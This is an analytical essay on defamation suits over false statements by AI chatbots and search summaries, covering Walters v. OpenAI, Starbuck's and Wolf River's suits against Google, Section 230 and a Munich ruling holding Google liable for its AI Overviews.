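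Walters compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who opens with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". He relied on *Smith v. Stewart*, a 2008 Georgia decision under which, by his account, calling a book a novel does not protect its author if readers could reasonably take a passage as fact. OpenAI cited cases in which cautious wording had defeated a claim, including one where the defendant had predicted that an audit "should prove" fraud. Walters replied that those speakers had hedged the accusation itself, while ChatGPT stated its accusation flatly and OpenAI attached a general notice to everything.

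He had the stronger argument, because a notice that covers every sentence equally does not help a reader identify the false one. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh had similarly argued in Reason's *Large Libel Models* that a company can still be liable for libel even if it warns that its output may be wrong. Goldman points out that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, suits of this kind are no longer viable.

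The ruling can be read more narrowly, because Riehl was unusually well equipped to doubt what ChatGPT told him. A landlord who asked a chatbot about a prospective tenant might get the same story of embezzlement, with the same warning under the text box, but would have no real complaint to compare it with, no friendship with the accused and perhaps no experience of invented answers. As Inforrm notes, Cason did not establish a general test based on a "reasonable AI user". Other legal systems also don't have to give warnings as much weight, and Google lost in Munich despite them.

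### The argument about strict liability

Cason's finding on meaning was enough to end the case, but she also ruled on fault. On that question, Walters's lawyer told her that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash a system" that makes up false statements about people at random, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

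The judge replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. The rule Walters wanted would make OpenAI liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took", which she said would be "strict liability, not negligence".

Cason's reasoning is a sound answer to that argument. Suppose one developer's model makes one false accusation in every thousand answers, and another developer, after years of work, gets the rate down to one in ten million. Both know that some false accusations will occur. If that knowledge were enough for negligence, both would be liable for every one of them, and the second developer's work would make no legal difference. The proofs of unavoidable error support Cason here, because if every useful model makes some errors, knowing about them cannot distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

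OpenAI could have avoided all of ChatGPT's errors by not releasing it. In principle, negligence law can treat engaging in an activity at all as careless. But Walters would then have had to show that the harm OpenAI could expect outweighed the product's value, and he did not compare the two.

OpenAI may still have owed a particular precaution, since modest care might have prevented this error even if no amount of care could eliminate every error. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the central question in such cases is whether a reasonable actor should have anticipated the category of risk and taken proportionate steps against it. Under that approach, knowing that a model makes errors is a reason to look for precautions.

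Judging from the chat logs, one possible precaution was to program ChatGPT to return a fixed message whenever a prompt contained a link and little else. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not open links, so if it had only a link to a new document, any summary it gave was almost certain to be invented. OpenAI could have foreseen, without knowing anything about Walters, that users would paste in links and insist on an answer. The filter would have blocked the answer that introduced the embezzlement, and probably the one that named Walters.

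ChatGPT would have lost very few correct answers by abstaining in such cases. It had also abstained correctly the first time, one second after Riehl's request. This error was therefore very different from the hard cases in the proofs.

It is harder to say whether a reasonable developer would have installed the filter by May 2023. That depends on how often people pasted in bare links, how many legitimate requests the filter would have blocked, what rival companies did and what OpenAI's engineers already knew. A claimant could have investigated all of this before trial.

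### The evidence that Walters did not offer

In Georgia defamation cases, the standard of care is what a reasonable publisher in the defendant's position would have done, using the skill and experience normal in its profession. OpenAI cited *Gettner v. Fitzgerald*, a 2009 Georgia decision, for the principle that the profession sets much of this standard and that proof would normally come from a qualified expert. Walters offered no evidence of the standard and argued mainly that negligence is a question for a jury. He also asserted in his brief that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although OpenAI had devoted a separate section of its own brief to denying it.

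OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, reported that the company had gone to "great lengths" to reduce confabulation, including adjusting its models with human feedback. He also wrote that all the major language models could make this kind of error, and that it was "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" they might do so. He said a developer could not feasibly monitor the accuracy of answers that a model generates almost instantly.

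Those points are about preventing every error and checking every answer, so they don't rule out a narrow filter for links that the software cannot open. But Walters did not rebut White's report, and a judge deciding a motion for summary judgment is not supposed to supply the missing evidence. Goldman suggests that people who sue a giant company over its core business rebut its experts.

Cason, who had evidence from only one side on the point, held that Walters had failed to prove negligence and also found that OpenAI "exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT". She cited its "industry-leading efforts" to reduce errors and its repeated warnings. Goldman objects that a company of OpenAI's size "essentially sets its own industry standard" and will probably always meet it, while smaller developers may struggle. Goldman also expects expensive disputes over what counts as the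 industry and whether a company should have adopted newer methods that work better.

The objection has merit because the leading company in a careless industry may still be careless. American negligence law has long recognized this. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for lost barges because their tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tugs then carried no radio. Georgia's defamation rule defers more to professional custom, but by OpenAI's own account the profession sets the standard only "to a substantial degree". An expert for Walters could have argued that the whole industry was neglecting an obvious precaution.

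Finding such an expert is expensive, and the developer holds most of the relevant information. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model's behavior closely resembled an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. An invented accusation of embezzlement might qualify, although OpenAI would answer that its warnings had lowered legitimate expectations. The doctrine would make negligence easier to prove while keeping fault as the basis of liability, which matters in American defamation law.

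### Why American defamation law requires fault

Georgia could not have adopted the rule that Cason rejected. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that states may choose their own standard of liability for publishers and broadcasters who defame private people, "so long as they do not impose liability without fault" (quoted in *Appleby v. Daily Hampshire Gazette*, a Massachusetts decision). The case concerned a lawyer whom a magazine had falsely linked to communism. Negligence is therefore the least fault a state can require when a private person sues.

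*Gertz* also restricts damages when the false statement concerns a public matter. Even a private person must then prove actual malice to recover punitive or presumed damages, and one who proves only negligence must show actual injury.

Like the actual-malice rule from *Sullivan*, these limits keep the fear of lawsuits over honest mistakes from discouraging speech. A developer can make a similar argument, since a chatbot built never to risk a false accusation would also withhold many true ones. The comparison with the press is imperfect because nobody at OpenAI chose to accuse Walters, whereas a newspaper chooses which stories to publish. Cason nevertheless measured OpenAI against a reasonable publisher, so the fault requirement applied to the company.

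Outside defamation, the fact that a danger is unavoidable can be a reason to impose liability. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of dynamite blasting, where debris may land somewhere unexpected even if everyone takes reasonable care. American courts hold blasters strictly liable because care cannot remove the danger. So the fact that some errors are unavoidable does not by itself favor developers. It favored OpenAI because Walters sued for defamation, which requires fault. Someone who loses money or is injured by relying on a false answer might sue under a branch of law that does not require fault, and *Gertz* would then be a less obvious obstacle.

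### Knowing about errors and knowing about this one

Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights. Walters called himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights" and testified that his radio program drew 1.2 million people for each 15-minute segment. He accepted that he was prominent in gun-rights circles but denied that the accusation was part of any existing public controversy. There had been no debate about embezzlement at the foundation before ChatGPT fabricated the accusation, and he argued that a defendant should not be able to create the controversy that makes its victim a public figure.

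That argument deserves more attention than it has received, because a confabulated scandal often involves no real controversy. OpenAI responded by defining the controversy more broadly, as the advocacy of gun-rights groups, and arguing that an accusation of theft would affect how much the public trusted Walters on that subject. Under a definition that broad, almost any invented crime could count as relevant to an activist's public role.

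Because Walters counted as a public figure, he needed clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. He argued that OpenAI was reckless because it knew that ChatGPT made things up, warned users about this and still kept the product running. He also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". OpenAI presented the warnings as proof that it had taken care.

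Cason required awareness that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false, according to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this. Knowing that a model makes errors is different from knowing that a particular output is probably false. If 3% of a model's statements about people are false, its developer can be certain that a million such statements will include many falsehoods, even though any given one is probably true.

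The reasoning supports OpenAI less if one considers only ChatGPT's summaries of links it could not open, nearly all of which would be false. An engineer who knew that ChatGPT was producing these summaries would have known that the next one was probably false, even without having heard of Walters. Walters did not show that any engineer knew about them, so the court did not decide how to treat knowledge of a particular failure.

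OpenAI also argued that a claimant must identify the individuals within a company who acted with actual malice. Walters objected that a developer could then escape liability by removing people from the process, no matter how severe the defamation. OpenAI did little to answer this objection when it wrote in its brief that Walters was "highly unlikely" ever to meet the standard because the statements were "a computer output". Goldman reads the ruling as implying that a company that takes steps to reduce confabulation cannot have acted with actual malice.

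A complaint could change this by giving someone at the company knowledge of a specific false statement. The Digital Media Law Project's *Proving Fault* explains that failing to correct a statement after publication is generally not enough to prove actual malice, which depends on what the defendant knew when publishing. But if a chatbot repeats the accusation to a new user after the complaint, that is a new statement, and the company can no longer say that nobody there knew it was false. Walters did not complain to OpenAI before suing, and he did not know of any case in which the accusation was repeated.

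### A claimant without a loss

The third ground was the least contentious. Walters testified that he had suffered no harm, and he sought no actual damages. OpenAI also produced text messages in which he celebrated the "massive publicity" the lawsuit had brought him.

Walters asked instead for presumed damages because the output had accused him of crimes. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that, in Cason's view, Walters's own admission rebutted any presumption of harm. The limits from *Gertz* also applied, because she treated the accusation as a matter of public concern. Walters had tried to avoid those limits by noting that ChatGPT sent the accusation to only one person and citing *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), in which the Supreme Court gave less protection to a false credit report sent to five subscribers.

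Georgia law also requires anyone seeking punitive damages for libel to request a correction or retraction before suing. Walters argued that a request would have been futile because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not retract a statement in a finished chat. He had a point about Riehl, but a request would have put OpenAI on notice, and he could then have asked in the lawsuit how the company responded.

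### How commentators have read the ruling

Cason's order is a trial court's decision on a thin record and does not bind other courts. Goldman considers the suit so weak that it offers only "limited insights" into when developers might be liable, but others have drawn broader lessons from it.

AEI argues that the ruling is good policy because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check chatbot output, since a newspaper that prints an invented accusation is easier to sue than the developer. This works when the accusation reaches the public through a journalist, but it does not help a person whose employer or landlord reads it, believes it and never repeats it.

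Fuller (2026), in *Defamation by AI*, also expects claims to move toward people who republish AI output, even if developers keep winning. These people may find it hard to use the defenses available to newspapers. In *Appleby*, the trial judge had ruled that a newspaper was not negligent in reprinting a reputable wire service's article word for word, unless the story was improbable on its face. A chatbot that warns users to check its answers is a poor substitute for a reputable wire service, and the warnings that helped OpenAI would count against a republisher who ignored them.

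Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, argue that because some confabulation is unavoidable, defamation law should give it "breathing space", as it does for some human errors. To qualify, developers would have to warn users about the risk and keep search records for a limited time so that claimants could find evidence of harm to their reputations. Developers who complied would be treated as distributors of information, as bookshops traditionally are, and would usually be liable only for falsehoods they knew or had reason to know about.

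The record-keeping duty addresses a problem that Walters himself raised when he told the court that he might have lost business because of the accusation but had "no way of knowing". The other duty requires less than it seems to, because OpenAI was already warning its users. Distributor status would again make the dispute depend on what the company knew about a particular falsehood, so it would do little for the first person a model defames.

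The law firm Benesch (2026) sees a gap between the damage that false AI statements do to reputations and the remedies that courts have so far granted. It advises claimants to gather proof of real harm, reliance by other people, repeated errors and notice to the company. Walters had almost none of this evidence. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that he complained to Google before he sued, and the Delaware court hearing his case did not accept *Walters* as a reason to dismiss it at the outset.

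## Two suits against Google: prior complaints and lost customers

Two suits against Google raise the questions of notice and concrete loss, which the law firm Haynes Boone lists among those that *Walters* left open. Both suits rest on allegations that the plaintiffs have not yet had to prove. Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, alleges that Google's AI kept generating accusations that he had committed crimes after he told the company its output about him was false. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that it lost customers who read about a lawsuit that Google's AI invented.

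### Starbuck's complaints to Google

Delaware judge Meghan Adams sets out Starbuck's allegations in her opinion, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's first chatbot built on a large language model, was falsely tying him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if a user asked. On December 13 he posted about this on X, tagging Google, its chief executive Sundar Pichai and senior scientist Jeff Dean, and asked for a correction. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day, and they exchanged emails.

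Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, in February 2024. Starbuck posted again that month and tagged Jack Krawczyk, a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then followed his account. Two days after that post, Sonnenberg wrote to Starbuck that she had tried and failed to help him and had handed in her resignation.

His account of the next 17 months is vague. On July 31 and August 12, 2025, he sent Google two letters, which reached its legal department. He is suing over 22 outputs, all of which he dates after both letters, between August 14 and October 17. Four placed him at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and nine contained accusations of sexual misconduct or assault. Others described a fictitious ex-wife, a conviction for violating a restraining order and a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of this is true.

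In his complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), Starbuck accuses Google of spreading falsehoods about him for nearly two years, but he seeks damages only for statements from 2025. He uses the earlier Bard episode only as evidence of what Google knew. Some press coverage has blurred these dates. Claims Journal described the case as one about Bard, and ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes a Google spokesperson who attributed most of the allegations to Bard errors that the company had addressed in 2023.

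Starbuck had already sued Meta in April 2025, after its chatbot also placed him at the Capitol riot. According to Fortune, he learned of that accusation when a Harley-Davidson dealership, unhappy with his campaign against the company, posted a screenshot of it. The screenshot was better evidence that a real person had seen the accusation than anything he has yet described in the Google case. The Meta case settled in August 2025 without a ruling. A Verge report copied by techyes says Meta also hired Starbuck to advise it on political bias in its chatbot. Another early suit, by Jeffery Battle, a technologist whom Microsoft's Bing had confused with a convicted terrorist, went to private arbitration. Adams therefore had few American decisions to consult besides *Walters*.

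### Why the judge let the case continue

Google asked Adams to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. She rejected all three arguments on July 24, 2026. At this stage a Delaware judge accepts the claimant's factual allegations and asks whether it is reasonably conceivable that he could win, which requires only that success be possible.

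Google objected that Starbuck had not shown publication, the legal requirement that a defamatory statement reach someone other than its subject, because he had not said who received any of the 22 outputs. It also suggested that he had produced at least some of them himself. Mind Matters (2025) quotes Google's motion as arguing that doing so would "foreclose any claim for defamation", and techyes reports that Google blamed his "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations". Google has a point, because a false statement that only its subject reads does not damage a reputation.

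Starbuck said that his children and colleagues had received the outputs, and that two people had approached him in 2025. One was a woman whose mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his business causes. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), a member of the group had looked up a Google AI biography of him, and the woman asked him whether the accusations by women were true. The other was a stranger who had read, and believed, that Starbuck took part in the riot.

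The third set was by far the largest. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could hardly rely on that figure while claiming that the software habitually produced falsehoods about him. Adams held that the figure might be right, since the software might track its users and might have counted correctly and reported the count without manipulation. She called the figure the "necessary link" between the 22 outputs and people who could have read them.

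This is the weakest part of her reasoning. A chatbot ordinarily has no access to records of what it has told other users, and a precise number with no record behind it is a typical confabulation. Google's logs should show whether anyone else received the outputs. If they don't, Starbuck will depend on witnesses, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that he would probably have to name the two people who approached him and have them testify.

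According to Mind Matters, Google's motion argued that a reasonable reader would not believe the outputs, citing its own warnings and "the well-known evidence of LLM hallucination." On that view, a company has less to answer for as its product's errors become more notorious. But that notoriety also shows that Google knew about the errors, and the stranger who asked Starbuck about the riot had apparently believed what he read.

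Adams did not decide how much the warnings should count. Starbuck's complaint did not mention them, and she could not tell what they said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them. She left those questions for discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other.

Both sides accepted for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck was a public figure, so he will eventually have to prove that the people at Google responsible for the outputs acted with actual malice. Adams thought it possible that Starbuck's two letters had identified the same 22 accusations and reached the right people, who then did nothing. When Google objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers and not its engineers, she replied that the legal department might include people responsible for policing the AI's output.

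Neither side had shown her the letters, so their contents may matter a great deal later. The letters predate all 22 outputs, so they could have identified the accusations in those outputs only if Google's AI had made the same accusations before. That is plausible for the sexual offenses and the riot, but less so for the shooting, which appears in the list only on October 17, more than two months after the second letter.

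Google relied on *Walters* for both publication and actual malice. Adams distinguished the case mainly because the Georgia judge had ruled after discovery, with unrebutted expert evidence and a full account of what the reader had seen. She also noted that Delaware does not require proof that a recipient believed the accusation, so one of OpenAI's better arguments would not help Google there. Walters had argued only that OpenAI knew its product made errors, whereas Starbuck alleges that he warned Google about false statements about him and that Google deliberately designed its AI to defame him.

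On the third ground, damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume harm from defamation. Adams found that Starbuck's alleged emotional distress, including fear that someone would attack his family, was enough under the law of either state.

The result depends largely on Delaware's lenient standard. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, which Adams described as a more demanding test than whether it is possible. A federal judge might well have disregarded the 2.8 million recipients. Yet in September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let James Keene proceed with part of his suit over Google's false reports of a life sentence, as Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) also records. Bot Mutiny reports that Keene, like Starbuck, has to prove actual malice, and that the judge treated whether there was a disclaimer as a disputed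 fact. A claimant who complained first can therefore survive a motion to dismiss under the stricter standard too.

### The alleged confession

Starbuck's oddest evidence is the AI's answers about itself. He alleges that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to harm the reputations of people whose politics Google's executives dislike. ABA Journal quotes another answer, in which Gemini described itself as having "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" when asked about him.

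Google attributed the supposed admission of bias to manipulative prompts, but Adams would not assume this without evidence. She wrote that the AI might be able to examine its own design, and that it might have found and accurately reported that Google had built it to defame people like Starbuck. She called this theory, which Calvert later took up, "sensational," but she allowed it to count toward actual malice for now.

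Eugene Volokh, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy, called the AI's statements about itself "red herrings" that are neither admissions by Google nor evidence of the facts. That seems right. A language model writes about its own design as it writes about anything else, by predicting likely text, and a user who presses it about political bias makes an admission of bias likely. Even a model that could report some features of its own workings would have no obvious source of information about why an executive had approved them. Starbuck's theory also requires trusting the AI's explanation of its errors while treating it as unreliable about his life.

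Discovery could produce better evidence, such as instructions to the model about Starbuck or emails about him. If these showed that someone at Google had arranged for the false accusations, the proofs about unavoidable error would not apply, because they don't cover falsehoods that somebody ordered. Even if the confession is worthless, Starbuck's complaints to Google remain as separate evidence.

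### What a complaint changes

A complaint alerts the developer to a specific falsehood, not just the general risk of error. Once someone reports that a model has placed Starbuck at the Capitol riot and gives good evidence that he wasn't there, the developer no longer has to predict that error to prevent it, whatever the model's minimum error rate.

For actual malice, the change supplies the knowledge that Walters could not show. Discussing Starbuck's claim, Volokh wrote that continued publication after Google's staff knew of the false statements "might be seen as enough". For negligence, the change makes a precaution much easier, because the developer needs to look for only one known accusation, not every accusation its model might invent.

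But a complaint does not automatically give the recipient knowledge that a statement is false. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court observed that people accused of wrongdoing routinely deny it, so a newspaper need not accept a denial. A reporter with a good source may reasonably disbelieve the person who complains. A developer whose model made up its source has much weaker grounds for disbelief, because it can look for the source, find that there isn't one and conclude that the complaint is probably justified.

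Keene's amended complaint of October 2026 alleges more strongly than Starbuck's that Google knew about the false statements. Bot Mutiny reports that Keene complained to Google at least three times in 2025 and that, according to him, the company apologized privately and blamed the statements on an unknown error by its AI. If he can prove that Google responded this way, he won't have to argue about whether anyone there read and believed his messages. He alleges that about a year later, in June 2026, Google again reported that he was serving a life sentence.

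The developer also needs a reasonable time to act. Five of Starbuck's 22 outputs date from two days after his second letter, when Google's lawyers may still have been reading it. The last output came 66 days after that letter. Google would find that delay much harder to explain if the letters had identified the accusation.

### Blocking a false claim

In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh proposes that a developer should have to block a specific false claim once someone has reported it. Social media companies can delete a defamatory post, but a chatbot composes each answer anew, so there may be no stored statement to remove. The developer would instead keep a list of known falsehoods and check new answers against it. If the list included the claim that Starbuck took part in the riot, software would check every answer that mentioned him and withhold or rewrite any that repeated the claim.

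If Google had made such an entry after the August 15 output, it could have stopped the three later outputs that repeated the accusation, even without an error-free model. The entry would not have prevented the first false answer. Volokh's proposal therefore limits repeated harm, but the first person harmed by an error must rely on other rules.

A filter that searched for the exact words of one of Starbuck's nine outputs about sexual misconduct would miss the other eight, because their victims, places and dates differ. A second language model could compare meanings instead, but it would make mistakes of its own. Somebody must also decide how broad each entry in the filter should be. An entry covering one invented assault is too narrow to be much use. If the entry covered every crime, it might have caught the shooting as well, but it would also suppress a true report if Starbuck ever committed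 one. Even with a well-chosen entry, the filter has to distinguish an answer that accuses him from one that explains his lawsuit.

Keene's case shows that repeated and new errors can be hard to tell apart. He first complained about reports that he was serving a life sentence and had murdered three women. The June 2026 answer about a life sentence repeats, in substance, a claim he had complained about, so a blocking duty should cover it. In July and September, he alleges, Google called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and described a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. He denies the weapons offenses and objects to "kingpin". These claims are new. His earlier complaints gave Google a reason to check its answers about him more carefully, but they were not notice that these particular words were false.

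New model versions are a smaller problem. If a developer corrects a falsehood by adjusting the model, the correction may disappear when it trains a replacement. A list outside the model can stay in place, and the company could apply it to both its chatbot and its search summaries. Changing a product's name also doesn't make employees forget what they have learned. Adams took a similar view when she declined to disregard the complaints about Bard, because Google had combined Bard with Gemini. But Google lets people download Gemma, another model that Starbuck mentions, and run it themselves. A list on Google's servers could not control those copies.

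The harder problem is false complaints. A contractor with a real fraud conviction could tell a developer that its model made the conviction up and ask it to block any mention. Because blocking takes almost no effort and checking takes time, a nervous company might suppress the truth. This would hurt the contractor's future customers, who wouldn't know about the conviction.

A rule could reduce the danger by asking complainants for the false answer, the prompt and any available evidence. The developer would then look for a reliable source. The developer could keep the answer and cite a court record if one supported the conviction, but should block the claim if the only source were a nonexistent article. Volokh's proposal therefore works better for pure confabulations, which have no real source, than for answers that repeat one side of a dispute, where the developer would have to judge who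 was telling the truth.

### Wolf River's canceled contracts

Wolf River's suit depends less on notice. According to its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), Wolf River employees found on about September 2, 2024 that Google was reporting that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. The report appeared in an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. The attorney general had sued other solar companies but not Wolf River.

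The summary cited four web pages. Wolf River alleges that none of them reported such a lawsuit and that two, a press release from the attorney general and a local news article, did not mention the company. Another summary dated the imaginary case to April 2022, a second dated it to March 2024, and a third associated Wolf River with judgments that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name.

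Google's software had the relevant pages available, so the error floor for facts seen once in training does not explain this mistake. One possible precaution would be to check that at least one cited page reports that a named business is a defendant before displaying that statement. Wolf River would still need evidence that Google could have done this reliably and at reasonable cost in 2024.

The company describes four customers who left within nine days in March 2025.

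| Date | What the customer did, according to Wolf River | Price |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Ended a contract, mentioning lawsuits that appeared on Google | $39,680 |
| March 4 | Turned down a proposal because of the attorney general's supposed suit | $26,400 |
| March 5 | Ended a contract although the chief executive explained that the report was false | $150,000 |
| March 11 | A non-profit ended solar and lighting projects because of "several lawsuits" | $174,044 |

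These add up to about $390,000. That total measures prices, not profits, and is much smaller than the company's demands. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* reports that Wolf River claimed $24.7 million in losses for 2024 alone and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Wolf River will need much more evidence to support those figures. Google can also ask whether some customers were reacting to genuine bad reviews or to news coverage of hidden fees in the solar industry.

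Even so, Wolf River's case is a far better test of harm than Walters's was. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, considers the outcome of Walters's case hard to dispute, partly because only one person received the accusation. Wolf River says that several customers read the accusation and acted on it, and that one sent its sales representative a screenshot. A Reddit user repeated the story, and someone who had just interviewed for a job at the company replied that it raised "major red flags". The customer who canceled the $150,000 contract did so after hearing the chief executive deny the accusation, which suggests that correcting a false report may not undo its effects.

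The case is also a better test of disclaimers. ChatGPT's warning stayed below the text box throughout Riehl's conversation. Wolf River alleges that Google's notice appeared only if a reader clicked "Show more", and that it read "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional." Someone choosing a solar installer is not looking for legal advice, and the notice did not warn that the lawsuit might not exist. A customer who only searched for the company's name also did much less than Riehl to prompt a made-up answer.

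Wolf River may also need to prove less about fault. Volokh notes that it appears not to be a public figure, so proving negligence should be enough for it to recover losses it can prove. If it also wants presumed damages, and a court considers the accusation a matter of public concern, it will have to show actual malice under *Gertz*. Its complaint is poorly suited to proving negligence. Wolf River accuses Google of acting "knowingly, intentionally, and maliciously" but does not describe a warning to Google before the suit or identify what a careful company would have done differently. It still has to supply the kind of expert evidence that Walters lacked. If Google repeated the accusation after receiving the complaint on March 14, 2025, that would raise the same issue of notice as in Starbuck's case.

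So far the only important ruling has been about which court should hear the case. Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court, and Google moved the case to federal court on June 9, 2025. Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back in January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it. The complaint had arrived in March with a $24.7 million demand, so Google knew then that enough money was at stake for a federal case.

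The return to state court may help Wolf River, since federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases early. Minnesota's Supreme Court declined to adopt the federal plausibility test in *Walsh v. U.S. Bank* (2014), so the company's complaint has to meet only a lenient standard, much like Delaware's. Bryan's order left the state court to decide whether the summaries were true, whether Google took enough care and what the company lost.

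### Whether Section 230 covers AI output

Section 230 might have shielded Google from both suits, but its immunity covers only information from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a company that is only partly responsible for a statement can still lose the immunity.

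The immunity usually covers traditional search results. In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), cited in Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), a federal court applied it to allegedly fraudulent advertisements that other companies had placed with Google. Google's software had suggested keywords to the advertisers, but the court still applied the immunity because they remained free to write their own advertisements.

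A developer could argue that its model is a more elaborate tool of the same kind, since it learned from other people's writing and often summarizes their pages. The argument is weak when the model invents the accusation. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The false claim about a lawsuit makes the Wolf River summaries defamatory, and if the company is right about the cited pages, Google's software contributed that entire claim. Wolf River anticipated the defense by alleging that Google was the "information content provider" and that the accusations appeared nowhere else.

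Some errors are harder to classify. If an AI summary accurately repeats a newspaper's false story, there is a good argument that the newspaper is the provider, even though the software chose the words. In Battle's case, the account of a terrorist's conviction was presumably true of the other man, and Bing's contribution was the defamatory part, attaching that account to Battle.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 protects text generated by AI. During the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it would not, because such text goes beyond selecting or organizing other people's content. The Court then resolved the case without interpreting the statute.

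Google did not invoke Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit, so Adams's ruling sets no precedent on that immunity. For the purposes of the motion, Google also assumed that AI output can be defamatory. It may have had tactical reasons for not invoking Section 230, but the defense would have required it to identify someone else who had provided the accusations, and Starbuck alleges that even the sources were fabricated.

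The immunity would also have made Starbuck's complaints legally useless. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man received threats after an anonymous user posted false messages in his name, and he repeatedly asked the company to remove them. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online even after it knew about the messages, partly because liability based on notice would encourage services to delete anything that drew a complaint. If the same rule applied to AI answers, Google could have read both of Starbuck's letters, believed them and left its software unchanged without becoming liable.

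## The Munich ruling: AI answers as the company's own statements

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held that false accusations in two of Google's AI Overviews were Google's own statements, and it ordered the company to stop making them. Google had argued that it was only showing other people's information, much as an American company invoking Section 230 would. In the judgment, LG München I (2026), the court applied a rule that did not require it to ask whether Google had been careless, so a company gains little under that rule by proving that some errors are unavoidable. The risk of further errors even helped the two publishers who had sued.

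### Somebody else's scam

One of the publishers is a Munich company with 12 imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. On January 20, 2026, a Google search for the shop's name and *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam") produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. Google did not dispute that its autocomplete suggested *Betrugsmasche* to people who typed the company's name.

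The overview then listed the features of the supposed scam and told readers what to do about it. A second search six days later produced a similar answer. Together, the two overviews accused the business of luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, billing people after phone calls that never took place, demanding money from customers who had already paid, and changing names to avoid identification.

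Both overviews cited a law firm's article warning about other companies. The article mentioned neither publisher, and the publishers produced a sworn statement that they had no connection with those companies. As in Ashley MacIsaac's case, the software seems to have attributed someone else's wrongdoing to the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. The lawyers then used the form. According to the publishers, a search on February 10 still produced much the same accusations. On February 24, Google asked for more information. Later overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that came up in similar contexts.

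Google argued that the complaints had not identified an obvious violation, because it could not know whether the publishers were connected to the other companies. It also pointed to genuine bad reviews, some from customers who said they had paid for subscriptions and received nothing. The judges answered that those customers were complaining about poor service, not about being tricked into subscribing. Because the main accusations were so damaging, Google had to show that they were true, and anonymous reviews were not enough.

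The judges treated the statement about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a factual claim. Google still lost on this point because the opinion rested mainly on the false link to the other companies. The judges also gave Google's free-speech interest less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at the company held it. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the "breathing space" that Lidsky and Daves want American law to give AI errors.

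The injunction bars Google from repeating eight accusations against the parent company and seven against the subsidiary. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for members of Google's management.

### An order that does not require fault

The publishers relied on sections 823 and 1004 of the German Civil Code. Together, these let a court order anyone to stop unlawfully interfering with a protected right, including a company's reputation. The claimant does not have to prove fault. The rule comes from property law. For example, if a tree's roots break a neighbor's pipe, the tree's owner may have to deal with the roots even if nobody could have known they were growing there.

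The German rule is stricter than the American requirement of fault, but its remedy is more limited. An injunction prevents future harm but does not pay for past losses. German law generally requires intent or negligence for damages, so a company that had lost customers, as Wolf River says it did, would still have to argue about how much care Google took.

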